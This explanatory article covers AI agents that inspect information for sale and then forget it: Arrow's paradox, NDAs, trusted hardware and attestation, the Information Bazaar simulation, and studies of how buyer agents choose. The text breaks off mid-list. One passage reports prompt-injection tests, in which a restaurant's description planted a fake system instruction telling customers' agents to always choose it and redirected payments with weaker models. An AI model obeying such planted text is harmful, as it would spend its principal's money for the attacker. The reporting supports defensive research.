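# AI buyers that inspect information and then forget it

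## Why information is hard to inspect before buying, and what it means for an AI to forget

The buyer's inspection paradox is an obstacle to trade in information. A buyer has to see information to know what it is worth, but after seeing it, the buyer has it and no longer needs to pay. Economists also call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. It makes inventions, datasets, research findings and trade secrets hard to sell, and the usual remedies have been legal: patents, confidentiality contracts and, when those fail, lawsuits.

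In the past few years, researchers have proposed a technical remedy in which an AI agent examines the information for the buyer, decides whether to buy, and forgets everything it saw if there is no deal. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. A buyer agent appraises and negotiates for the buyer, and a seller agent does the same for the seller. The scheme works only if the seller has good reason to believe that the agent will forget, which depends partly on the agent and partly on the machine it runs on. Two older arrangements address parts of the same problem. Data clean rooms let parties analyse combined data without receiving the raw records. In escrow, a third party or a program holds goods or money until both sides have met agreed conditions.

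### An inventor and an investor

Suppose an inventor has found a cheap way to keep a battery electrode from cracking, by mixing in a certain additive at a particular temperature. She approaches a battery manufacturer that invests in young companies. Its engineers have heard many such claims, so they want to know what the additive is before they recommend paying for the invention. If she names it, they can try it in their own laboratory that afternoon. She still has her invention, but the manufacturer no longer has a reason to pay her. Using disclosed information without paying for it is called expropriation.

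Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, wrote that a purchaser cannot know the value of information before having it, and by then "has in effect acquired it without cost". Arrow added that this problem would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information, but mostly the seller can't. Any purchaser can reproduce information for next to nothing, using it in production reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to separate one item of information from a similar one. In Arrow's example, someone who hears that a certain metal resists high heat and starts testing chemically related metals is using the discovery, but a patent system able to charge for that use would have to be impossibly complex. A battery manufacturer that learned of a useful additive could likewise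 test chemically related ones.

Arrow's first footnote cites Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) as an analysis from a similar point of view. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI agents that bargain over secret inventions, credits the dilemma to both economists. The dilemma and the harm it causes involve more than theft. Arrow observed that once an invention exists, society gains most if it spreads free of charge. But free spreading gives nobody a reason to pay for the research.

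### Withholding, and the market for lemons

A seller who expects this shows as little as possible. *The challenge of contracting for technological information* (Zeckhauser, 1996) describes how firms hold back critical parts even from customers who have signed confidentiality agreements, or demonstrate a prototype without letting anyone look inside. One example is Johnson-Grace, a small firm whose image compression America Online used. It resisted giving out its source code, and for a time it would not even discuss with Microsoft a product that interleaved compressed sound and video, because learning that such a product was possible might have spurred Microsoft to build one. America Online bought the firm in January 1996. Zeckhauser says that putting the buyer and seller of a technology under one owner is a frequent solution.

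The Microsoft episode is relevant to AI buyers because it shows how much just saying "yes, it works" can reveal. Zeckhauser repeats Arrow's remark that the main leak to the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb may have been the public fact that the American bomb had worked, rather than the espionage everyone worried about.

Buyers who cannot inspect information have to guess its value, and Arrow expected them to go by the average value of such information in the past. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to work out what happens when buyers rely on an average. Owners know whether their car is good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality on offer then falls, buyers lower what they will pay, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. In Akerlof's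 worked case, every car is worth 50% more to the buyers than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold, but none sells at any price.

Zeckhauser applied the same arithmetic to a patent. The owner knows the value *v* of keeping it. The buyer knows only that *v* lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that the patent is worth 1.5*v* in the buyer's hands. If the buyer bids 0.6, the owner accepts only when *v* is below 0.6, so the patents the buyer gets have an average *v* of 0.3. They are worth 0.45 on average to the buyer, who has paid 0.6 and so loses 0.15. Any bid *b* up to 1 gets patents worth an average of only 0.75*b* to the buyer, and bidding above 1 increases the loss, so the buyer does best to bid nothing.

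*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to information for sale online. In Akerlof's model, trade resumes once both sides know equally much about quality. A car buyer can easily arrange this by hiring a mechanic for an hour, and if the buyer then declines, the owner still has the car. But a chemist whom the manufacturer hires to assess the additive learns what it is, and still knows it if the manufacturer decides not to buy.

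### What non-disclosure agreements leave open

The usual legal protection is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises not to use the information or pass it on. But some sellers can't get one signed. Zwilling (2012), in *When is a Startup Non-Disclosure Really Required?*, reported that most of the investors and start-up advisers he knew hated NDAs and refused to sign them.

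Even with a signed agreement, the inventor still has to discover a breach and prove it. If the manufacturer launches a crack-free battery two years later and credits its own chemists, the evidence is in the manufacturer's notebooks, which she cannot inspect. In Greenberg v. Croydon Plastics (1974), a federal court in Pennsylvania observed that misuse of a trade secret "can rarely be proved by convincing direct evidence" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Carefully Connecting the Dots*, 2021). Stephenson and colleagues argue that a seller would in principle have to monitor every possible use of what she disclosed. Whoever took a secret may also sell or license it to another party, who may pass it on again, according to the guide to trade secrets from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

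The engineers cannot forget on request. Lawyers call what the engineers remember "residuals", and many NDAs contain a clause about it. According to the law firm Venable's *Residual Clauses in an NDA for M&A Transactions* (2018), a typical clause frees the recipient from liability for using whatever its people retain in unaided memory. *Remember remember residuals clauses in NDAs*, by the British firm Farrer & Co, says such clauses are particularly common in the NDAs of large technology and pharmaceutical companies. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025) gives the rationale that technical staff cannot always separate know-how they have retained from confidential material. The clause is reasonable for a million lines of source code, most of which nobody will remember. But if the secret is one additive and one temperature, the engineers can remember all of it, and the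 clause lets the recipient use it without liability.

The deals this prevents are hard to count because a conversation that never took place leaves no record. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, approached the question through corporate venture capital, the funds that operating companies use to buy stakes in start-ups. They studied 1,646 young ventures that received funding in the 1990s. A venture was less likely to pair up with a corporation that sold products in the industry its invention targeted if intellectual property protection there was weak, and more likely to if protection was strong.

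The reversal is persuasive because, if corporations merely disliked ventures close to their own business, overlap should have counted against a deal under both regimes. Still, Dushnitsky and Shaver only infer that fear of imitation explains it, and all 1,646 ventures had found funding, so inventors who kept silent and found none are missing. The regimes may also differ in ways other than legal protection. Dushnitsky told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that strong patents are typical of pharmaceuticals and weak protection is common in information technology. The same article lists lawsuits and quarrels in which entrepreneurs accused corporate suitors of taking their secrets, including CardioVention's dispute with Medtronic.

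Entrepreneur & Innovation Exchange (2022) reported a milder view from interviews with 14 founders and investors in the United States and Europe. They did not see theft of their intellectual property as the biggest risk in dealing with a very large company, because such companies worry about their reputation. Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how often theft happens. Concern for reputation is a good reason for a famous company to behave well if it also wants to see the next start-up's ideas, but, like an NDA, it doesn't protect against misuse that is never discovered.

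### Deciding under an amnestic

If the difficulty is that people remember, one could try making them forget. In a comment under his forum post *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* (2024), John Wentworth suggested using an amnestic, a drug that stops a person from forming lasting memories. The buyer takes the drug, and the seller then explains the secret. While the buyer still understands it, he records a verified message in which he tells his later self whether to take the deal. When the drug wears off, he has the message but doesn't remember the secret.

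Wentworth had just read Neyman's *My hour of memoryless lucidity*, an account of the time after a dental operation when Neyman, by his own assessment, could reason normally but was not forming memories. Wentworth guessed that the negotiating trick would have little immediate practical value, and commenters gave some reasons. The drugs in question, benzodiazepines, are dangerous, and other people under sedation had not seemed lucid at all. One commenter raised a subtler problem. Some patients with brain damage cannot remember any new event but still improve at a skill they practise, so anyone offering a drug that blocks memory should first have to say which kind of memory it blocks. Neyman may have improved in this way too. Late in the hour he multiplied the same two numbers a second time, with no memory of the first attempt, and did it faster. One reader thought he had learned from the first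 attempt, but Neyman thought the drug was wearing off.

A language model makes the procedure practical without any drug. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers a computer uses to turn text into a reply. Reading a document does not change the weights, so a new run that does not include the document starts with no trace of it. This property is called statelessness. The model also reads the document with its full ability, which a sedated engineer might not.

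Rahaman and colleagues built their simulated market on these two capacities, to judge information and to forget it. But the marketplace software does the forgetting, by controlling the buyer agents and erasing what they decline to buy. Only an agent's weights are stateless, and a working agent has many other components. The commenter's question about which memory is meant applies to all of them.

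### Where a copy can survive

Suppose the manufacturer sends a buyer agent to read the inventor's description of the additive, and the agent then decides not to buy. The table shows where the description goes in a typical AI service.

| Place | How a copy gets there | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window, the text the model works from during a run | The agent loads the description and writes notes and reasoning about it | Ending the run and wiping the machine's working memory |
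| Cache | The server saves intermediate results so as not to process the same text twice | Wiping the cache, or running without one |
| Logs | The operator records inputs, outputs and errors for billing, repairs or abuse checks, and backs up the records | Deleting the records and every backup |
| The agent's memory store | The agent saves notes for use in later sessions | Deleting the notes, or running the agent without a store |
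| Later training | The operator adds logged text to the training data of a new model | Keeping the text out; after training, removal is difficult and hard to verify |
| The principal | The agent reports what it found | Nothing; one can only limit the report beforehand |

Using tools creates more copies of the information. For example, an agent checking whether the additive is new may search the web for it, which leaves the additive's name in the search company's logs.

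For the inventor selling the information, erasure means destroying every copy if no deal is made. She can't see the places where copies might be kept, which the manufacturer or its AI provider controls. If either promises to clear them, that promise is much like an NDA, because she would probably never notice a breach. Searching for leftover copies doesn't help either, since a search that finds nothing may have missed one. She needs a reason to think that no readable copy ever got out.

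### Protected hardware and attestation

The usual proposal for supplying that reason is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that keeps a running program and its data unreadable to the machine's owner and to other software. Normally whoever administers a computer can read anything in its memory. In a TEE the processor blocks such access and typically encrypts the memory as well. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program inside. An inspection could run like this:

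1. The inventor and the manufacturer agree on a program, including the model, its instructions and the rules for what may leave. Each computes the program's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anybody alters the program at all.
2. The manufacturer, or a cloud company, loads the program into the TEE. The processor takes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. Inside the TEE the program creates two matching keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
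4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, the public key and a random number that the inventor has just sent, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. The signature traces back to a secret in the chip for which the chip's maker vouches.
5. The inventor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with hers. Only if both are right does she encrypt the description with the public key and send it.
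6. The agent reads and decides. If it declines, the program shuts down and the private key is gone. The manufacturer's network may have kept the encrypted message, but nobody can open it any more.

She now has reason to believe the text was forgotten, because it was readable only inside one program, she knows which program, and that program has no instruction to put the text anywhere else. Stephenson and colleagues propose this kind of arrangement, in which a TEE either releases the invention in return for payment or deletes the session.

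Each link can fail. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that secretly copies its input to a log gets as valid an attestation as one that doesn't, so somebody competent has to read the code first. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover those and the connection to them. The inventor must also trust the chip and its maker. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real TEEs are not perfectly secure, and attacks published in 2025 broke several current designs.

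### Five requirements

Protected hardware addresses who can read the secret during the inspection and what is left afterwards. It doesn't make the agent a good judge of batteries or get the inventor paid. A complete arrangement has to meet five requirements, and a proposal can do well on some without addressing others.

1. Sealed inspection. While the agent examines the information, no person and no other program can read it, and the seller can check this before handing anything over.

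2. Competent appraisal. The agent's judgement is good enough for the principal to stake money on. An agent that cannot tell a working additive from a useless one puts the buyer back among the lemons. It also has to withstand the seller, who wrote the document it is reading and may have worded it to sway a language model.

3. Limited output. The output channel is everything that leaves the inspection: the decision, the price, any text, even the time taken. A yes or no carries at most one bit. A price in whole dollars up to a million can carry about 20 bits, room enough for a code that picks one additive out of a long list, and a page of free text can hold the entire invention. Buyers will want the page, because a bare yes is hard to trust. A buyer who can repeat the inspection with new questions gets a little more each time.

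4. Erasure. If no deal follows, every copy is destroyed, in all the places in the table, and the seller has grounds for believing so that go beyond the buyer's word.

5. Settlement of payment against delivery. If the agent accepts, the seller gets the money and the buyer gets the very information that the agent inspected. Without this a manufacturer could accept, receive the description and never pay, or an inventor could show the agent one recipe and deliver another.

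## The Information Bazaar: a simulated market with AI buyers that forget

In March 2024, Rahaman and colleagues made the first full proposal for a market with AI buyers that forget. They built a simulation of it, the Information Bazaar, mainly to test the second requirement, that an agent can judge information well enough to spend its principal's money. The idea was older. A reader commenting on the forum post *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had discussed giving this job to "ems", software copies of human minds, in *The Age of Em*. Unlike ems, which nobody can make yet, language models are available for anyone to run. A version of the Bazaar paper, *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a conference on language models in October 2024.

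### From tender to purchase

Vendor agents in the Bazaar sold passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them published in 2023. Each passage belonged to the institutions of the paper's first and last authors, and the vendors sold it on their behalf. Prices rose with the first author's citation count. An average passage cost about 10 credits, and the most expensive cost about 100. Vendors could not change their prices in response to demand.

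To get questions with known answers, Rahaman and colleagues had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write a question for each passage that the passage would answer. They filtered the questions by program and picked the best 110 by hand. They call the passage behind a question its "gold passage", and a good buyer should choose it if the price is reasonable. A purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer agent posts a tender on a bulletin board, giving its question and the most it may spend.
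2. Vendor agents search their collections and reply with a limited number of quotes. A quote contains the whole passage, its price and a score for how closely it matches the question.
3. The buyer agent removes duplicates and keeps the 50 quotes with the highest scores. A small ranking program then compares those passages with the question and keeps 3.
4. A language model reads the 3 passages and their prices, and decides which to buy, if any.
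5. The vendors of the accepted passages receive their credits, and the software erases the other passages from the agent's memory.
6. The agent writes a preliminary answer from what it has bought. If something is missing it asks follow-up questions, and each of those starts again at step 1.

The follow-up questions form a tree, at most three levels deep in the experiments. Once the agent runs out of questions or money, it works back up the tree, using the answer to each follow-up to improve the answer above it. The principal receives the final answer and can see the passages the agent paid for, but not the ones it declined.

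For step 4, Rahaman and colleagues used a technique they call debate prompting, in which the model writes an argument between two characters and then a verdict. Bobby wants the best possible answer, and Michael tries to limit spending. In one debate printed in the paper, the question is about models learning from examples in a prompt that differ from their training text. The characters agree that the cheapest of three passages doesn't answer the question directly and that a more expensive one comes closer. They buy only the cheapest because it cites many studies they could follow up.

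### What reading before buying changed

In the most direct test of inspection, each model chose among three passages for each of 30 questions. The gold passage was priced from 0 to 80 credits, and the other two were relevant and cost 10 credits each. The models chose once after reading the passages and once after seeing only the titles of the paper and section. The table shows the change that reading made, in the paper's own percentage measure.

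| What the model bought | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +4.79 | +17.24 | +18.34 |
| The gold passage and others | +3.83 | +1.38 | −13.06 |
| Only others | −3.45 | −14.75 | −6.65 |
| Nothing | −6.71 | −6.90 | +3.63 |

These four outcomes cover every case, so each column would add up to zero if the figures were plain percentage points. None does, so the figures are safest read for their direction and rough size. All three models bought the gold passage alone more often when they could read it. Most of the change came from no longer buying weaker passages along with the gold one for Llama 2, and from no longer buying a weaker passage instead of it for GPT-4. Buying the gold passage more often isn't always better, since a sensible buyer might well choose a weaker passage at 10 credits over the gold one at 80.

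Rahaman and colleagues then ran the whole market, with Llama 2 as the buyer because it was open and they could afford it. Budgets ranged from 10 to 200 credits, and larger budgets produced better answers. Buyers that could read passages tended to produce better answers than buyers that spent the same amount but saw only titles, and the advantage was clearest at higher spending. Without inspection, answers stopped improving after the buyer had spent about 50 credits, presumably because the extra money went on passages that contained less than their titles suggested. Part of the advantage may have come from the shortlist, however, because buyers without inspection also lacked the ranking program.

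GPT-4 judged the answers by writing a debate between two fictional professors who had to pick a winner. To check its judgement, two people independently judged 50 of the same comparisons without knowing which agent had written which answer. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a second person, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate bias. In a separate contest with a budget of 100 credits, GPT-4 preferred its own answers to those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledged that it might favour its own work and that they had no equally capable model to judge instead.

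The paper also contains a proof that inspection can't lower a buyer's expected benefit. The proof assumes that reading a passage never makes it less desirable than its title did, which is wrong whenever the title makes the passage sound better than it is. A better argument for inspection is that it lets the buyer decline passages that turn out to be worthless. Suppose a passage costs 10 credits and has a 30% chance of being worth 30 credits to the buyer and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Unread, it is worth 9 credits on average, so the buyer should decline it and gains nothing. A buyer that reads first pays only if the passage is good, and gains 20 credits three times in ten, or 6 credits on average. Sellers of good passages also gain, because they make sales they would otherwise have lost.

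This argument assumes that the buyer reads correctly, and the models of 2023 often did not. In one test, Rahaman and colleagues offered two rewordings of the same gold passage at the same price, so buying both wasted money. GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently avoided buying both, but GPT-3.5 did so only with debate prompting. When one rewording cost more than the other, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors. Debate prompting corrected most of GPT-3.5's errors and some of Llama 2's. Llama 2 was also less likely to buy the gold passage when its price was very low, perhaps because it took this as a sign of low quality.

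The order of the passages also affected the models' choices. Rahaman and colleagues took three passages for each of ten questions and showed them in all six possible orders. Llama 2 favoured the last passage at the expense of the middle one, GPT-3.5 tended to avoid the first, and GPT-4 had a slight bias against the last. All three models are long obsolete, but order still affects the choices of newer models.

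### No seller had to be convinced

The Bazaar simulation assumed that buyers would forget what they had inspected. The marketplace controlled the buyer agents, and the vendors were programs in the same simulation, so nobody had to convince them that the information had been deleted. The papers were also public, so a leak would not have harmed their owners. An inventor with a secret additive, however, would have to trust whoever ran the marketplace, because the design gives her no way to check what its software does with her text.

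A real version would also leak information in ways the simulation could ignore. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 run on OpenAI's servers, so every passage they read, including the declined ones, left the marketplace's machines. Every vendor can read the tender, which may reveal to a competitor what the buyer is working on. The decision to buy also leaks information. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* gives the example of Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of American legend. People are more likely to buy information confirming that Bigfoot exists than information denying it, so anyone who learns of the purchase can guess at the contents.

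Later work addresses some of what the Bazaar left out. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models the enforced forgetting that the Bazaar assumes, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) lets the buyer agent purchase context it needs to judge an offer.

The simulation had no dishonest sellers either. The passages were ordinary research prose, not written to influence a buyer agent. The vendors also supplied the relevance scores that the agent used to cut its list to 50 quotes, and a real vendor would have an incentive to inflate them. So the results are evidence that reading helps an AI buyer when the sellers are honest. Whether it also helps when sellers are dishonest depends on how easily they can sway the agent, which researchers have since studied in ordinary online shopping.

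### How later agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), AI agents shopped on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each. All three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales.

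Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page, so it didn't come from how the models process images. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who had learned what worked on the old version would have had to start again.

The agents also missed small advantages. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. These errors became rarer as the differences grew, and newer models made fewer of them. But the differences may well be small in an information market. Two consultants' reports on the same industry might differ in one table, and a buyer agent would have to notice which table is better.

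In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated whole conversations between customers' agents and the agents of businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The order of the search results hardly affected the stronger models, perhaps because they could still ask a business questions before choosing it. But every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business. Replying quickly was therefore worth far more to a business than improving its offer.

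When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

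The Bazaar's design happens to avoid much of this. Its buyer agent collects the quotes before it judges any of them, so a fast vendor gains nothing, and the language model compares only three passages. The effect of a passage's position is harder to deal with. A marketplace can shuffle the passages, which is fair to sellers in the long run, but an agent that always took the first passage in a shuffled list would be choosing at random. The agent could judge the same passages several times in different orders and buy only what it chooses consistently, though this takes more computing.

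Buyer agents also have to judge claims that the text alone can't establish. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents trade services like car repair, where only the expert knows what the customer needs. In one-off dealings these markets mostly broke down, unless the rules made experts liable or the experts cared about the total benefit to both sides. The customers' agents focused on the price and overlooked what they could infer from the markup about the expert's incentives, which left them open to exploitation. A buyer agent appraising the battery additive could have a similar problem. It can read the recipe and the inventor's test results, but it can't build the battery to check them, and false results may look just like true ones.

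### Principals who cannot tell

A principal may not notice when an agent does badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, with no human involvement once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the researchers gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. But the employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

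If a buyer agent wrongly turns down a valuable invention and then forgets it, nobody on the buyer's side can find the mistake, because forgetting erases the evidence. A record for later review would solve this, but it would be another copy for the seller to worry about. The principal therefore has to test the agent beforehand on information whose value is already known, much as Rahaman and colleagues did with their gold passages.

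### Sellers who write for the agent

Sellers can gain substantial market share just by changing their wording. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite the description of one product to appeal to the buyer agent, without inventing any features. On average, the rewritten product gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the combinations of product and model, but gains in the others went as high as 23.6 points. Each figure comes from a single rewrite, so a seller who kept trying could perhaps do better.

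In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a single sentence in a product description is worth. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, added a sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o as the buyer, a claim that headphones were a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%. The same sentence was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so its effect on GPT-4o depended on whether the experts were relevant to the product.

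Not all of this is clearly irrational, because having 10,000 customers is some evidence of quality. The clearest test of wording alone compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which give the same information. GPT-4o accepted a 22.3% higher price for the first version, while Llama 3.3 70B was indifferent. The differences between models are hard to interpret because a model whose choices depend heavily on price will seem less swayed by any sentence. Buecheler and colleagues also used only six pairs of products in each of two categories and forced the model to choose one from each pair, whereas a real buyer agent could decline both.

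Some sellers will lie. Bansal and colleagues had businesses add fake awards, invented customer numbers or false warnings about their competitors to their descriptions. They also tried prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent. One restaurant's description included a fake system instruction telling customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the strongest injections partly worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative business.

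Resistance has thus varied greatly between models, and the better results give some reason for optimism about newer ones. But resistance is harder in an information market than in a shop. A shop can reduce every product to a table of prices and specifications written by someone other than the seller. In the Bazaar, the seller's text is the product, and the agent has to read all of it. A dishonest inventor could hide a sentence meant for the agent in ten pages of plausible chemistry.

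Forgetting helps such a seller. A human buyer who catches an inventor cheating will remember it, but a buyer agent that erases what it declined won't, so the seller could keep submitting new versions until one succeeds. The marketplace can limit this by capping the number of offers, as the Bazaar does, or by recording which sellers have tried to manipulate an agent without recording the text. If a manipulated agent does buy, the principal can at least read what it paid for, and can complain or refuse to deal with that seller again.

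### Small payments without inspection

In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a market in which buyer agents pay very small sums for verified facts about a product, one at a time, without inspecting them first. New payment standards such as x402 have made this practical by letting a program pay a fraction of a cent for a single piece of data.

One of their examples is a used car. An agent wants a reliable hatchback for under £9,000, and the public listing gives only the basic facts. The agent pays the seller 25 pence for a summary of the service history, then £1.50 for fuller records with diagnostic codes and tyre measurements. It also pays other firms small fees to check whether the car is stolen or has unpaid finance. If the car still looks good, the agent might put £20 towards an independent inspection. If a check turns up unpaid finance, the agent walks away, having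 lost very little. For a replacement drive belt costing £15 to £35, the agent would spend only a few pence on information, mostly to confirm that the belt fits the engine and that the supplier is reputable.

The agent pays before it knows the answer, so the buyer's inspection paradox remains, but the proposal makes each blind purchase so cheap that a bad one hardly matters. The buyer doesn't need to forget anything, since it may keep everything it has paid for. For trust, the proposal relies on third parties, such as test laboratories, to verify the facts, and on reviewers who put up a stake that they lose if they turn out to be wrong.

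This works for cars because the information only helps the buyer decide about the car, whereas a manufacturer that pays 25 pence for the name of the battery additive already has the invention. The inventor could still charge small amounts for facts that don't reveal the secret, such as an independent laboratory's report on how many charging cycles the electrode survived. Buyers could then rule out weak inventions before anyone disclosed a recipe, and only the promising ones would need a sealed inspection.

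The seller also learns about the buyer from the payments. Ventirozos and Shardlow see this as an advantage, because an agent that has already spent £3 to £5 on a car is clearly serious, and the seller can give it more attention. But the seller can also tell what the buyer is worried about and how keen it is, and could raise the price accordingly. Ventirozos and Shardlow present their claims as hypotheses and their prices as illustrations, and they leave several problems for others to solve. One is that a seller may not offer unfavourable facts for sale. An agent can take a missing service record as a bad sign, but it can't ask for a test result if it doesn't know anyone ran the test.

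## Recursive inspection: buying the context needed to judge an offer

A buyer agent can misjudge an offer, even after reading it carefully, because it lacks a related fact. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir gave an example in a 2024 forum post, *Reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses*. Someone offers a shopper the information that only 5 out of 1,000 appliances were faulty in a randomised test. That sounds good until the shopper learns that the industry average is 1 in 1,000. The value of the information would also change if somebody else pointed out that the test never took place, or if the test's author confirmed it with a digital signature.

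In April 2026, Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh turned this into a formal objection to the Information Bazaar in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. Inspection shows a buyer what the information is, but its worth also depends on things the buyer doesn't know. They propose recursive inspection, in which the inspecting agent can return to the market to buy context, another agent inspects that context, and so on.

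### Value before and after inspection

Information is useful to a buyer if it improves a decision. Suppose the buyer has to make a choice *x* with an uncertain payoff *U*(*x*). Without further information it would make the choice *x*₀, which has the highest expected payoff. A seller then offers the answer *i* to some question *I*, at a price *p*. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define the value of that answer after inspection as:

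value after inspection = max E[*U*(*x*) | *I* = *i*] − E[*U*(*x*₀) | *I* = *i*] − *p*

E stands for the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the expected payoff of the best choice once the buyer knows the answer. The second is the expected payoff of the old choice, given the same knowledge. The value before inspection is the average of this quantity over all possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. A buyer who can't inspect has to rely on that average.

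### A persuasive claim and a missing fact

In the paper's example, the buyer forecasts an event by stating a probability *x* that it will happen. The buyer's payoff is ln *x* if the event happens and ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't, so it does best by stating the probability it believes.

For the battery manufacturer, the event might be that the additive works in full-size cells. The manufacturer initially gives this a 10% chance, and the inventor's test results raise its forecast to 40%. But the inventor tested only coin-sized cells, and if the manufacturer knew this, its forecast would be 20%.

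Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, which is 1.386, with ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, which is 0.693. Those are the gains if the event happens. Their formula for value after inspection also counts the loss if it doesn't. Leaving out the price, it gives these values in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

| What the buyer reads | Who judges its value | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
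| The claim | A buyer who knows only the claim | 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.5545 − 0.2433 | 0.311 |
| The claim and the context | A buyer who knows both | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 | 0.044 |
| The claim | Someone who also knows the context | 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.2773 − 0.3244 | −0.047 |

A seller paid by apparent value therefore earns seven times as much by hiding the context. The last row shows the harm to the buyer, who would have made a better forecast without reading anything. The buyer could not have seen any of this before inspection. In the full example, the persuasive claim appears in only one of 16 cases and the forecast otherwise falls slightly, to 8%, so the unread information is worth 0.022 nats on average.

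A shrewd buyer can partly defend itself by treating a seller's silence about the context as bad news. In the example, the context is favourable in two out of three cases where the claim is persuasive, and it would then raise the forecast to 50%, so a seller with favourable context would gladly reveal it. But this defence works only if the buyer knows that the seller has the missing fact, and the manufacturer may never have thought to ask about the size of the cells.

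However, someone else, such as a test laboratory, may know about the coin-sized cells. To a buyer who has already read the claim, that context is worth 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.092 nats, so the laboratory could make money by selling it if the market gave it a chance to.

### Why stacking two markets fails

The simplest way to give it that chance is to treat "which information should I buy?" as a separate decision and run the same kind of market for it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this successive inspection, and they use an example about food to show how it can fail.

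A diner can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best choice, rice is somewhat worse, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers on the first level offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. A seller on the second level offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. In successive inspection, each decision can use only the information bought for that decision. The agent uses the fact about boiling to choose between the first two facts, so it is no longer available when the diner chooses a meal. Even if all three facts are free, the best the agent can do is pass on the warning about legumes, and the diner eats rice.

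Recursive inspection keeps everything the agents bought on deeper levels, and each agent considers all the later decisions that its purchase might affect. It goes like this:

1. The buyer posts a question, and sellers reply with offers, each consisting of a text and a price.
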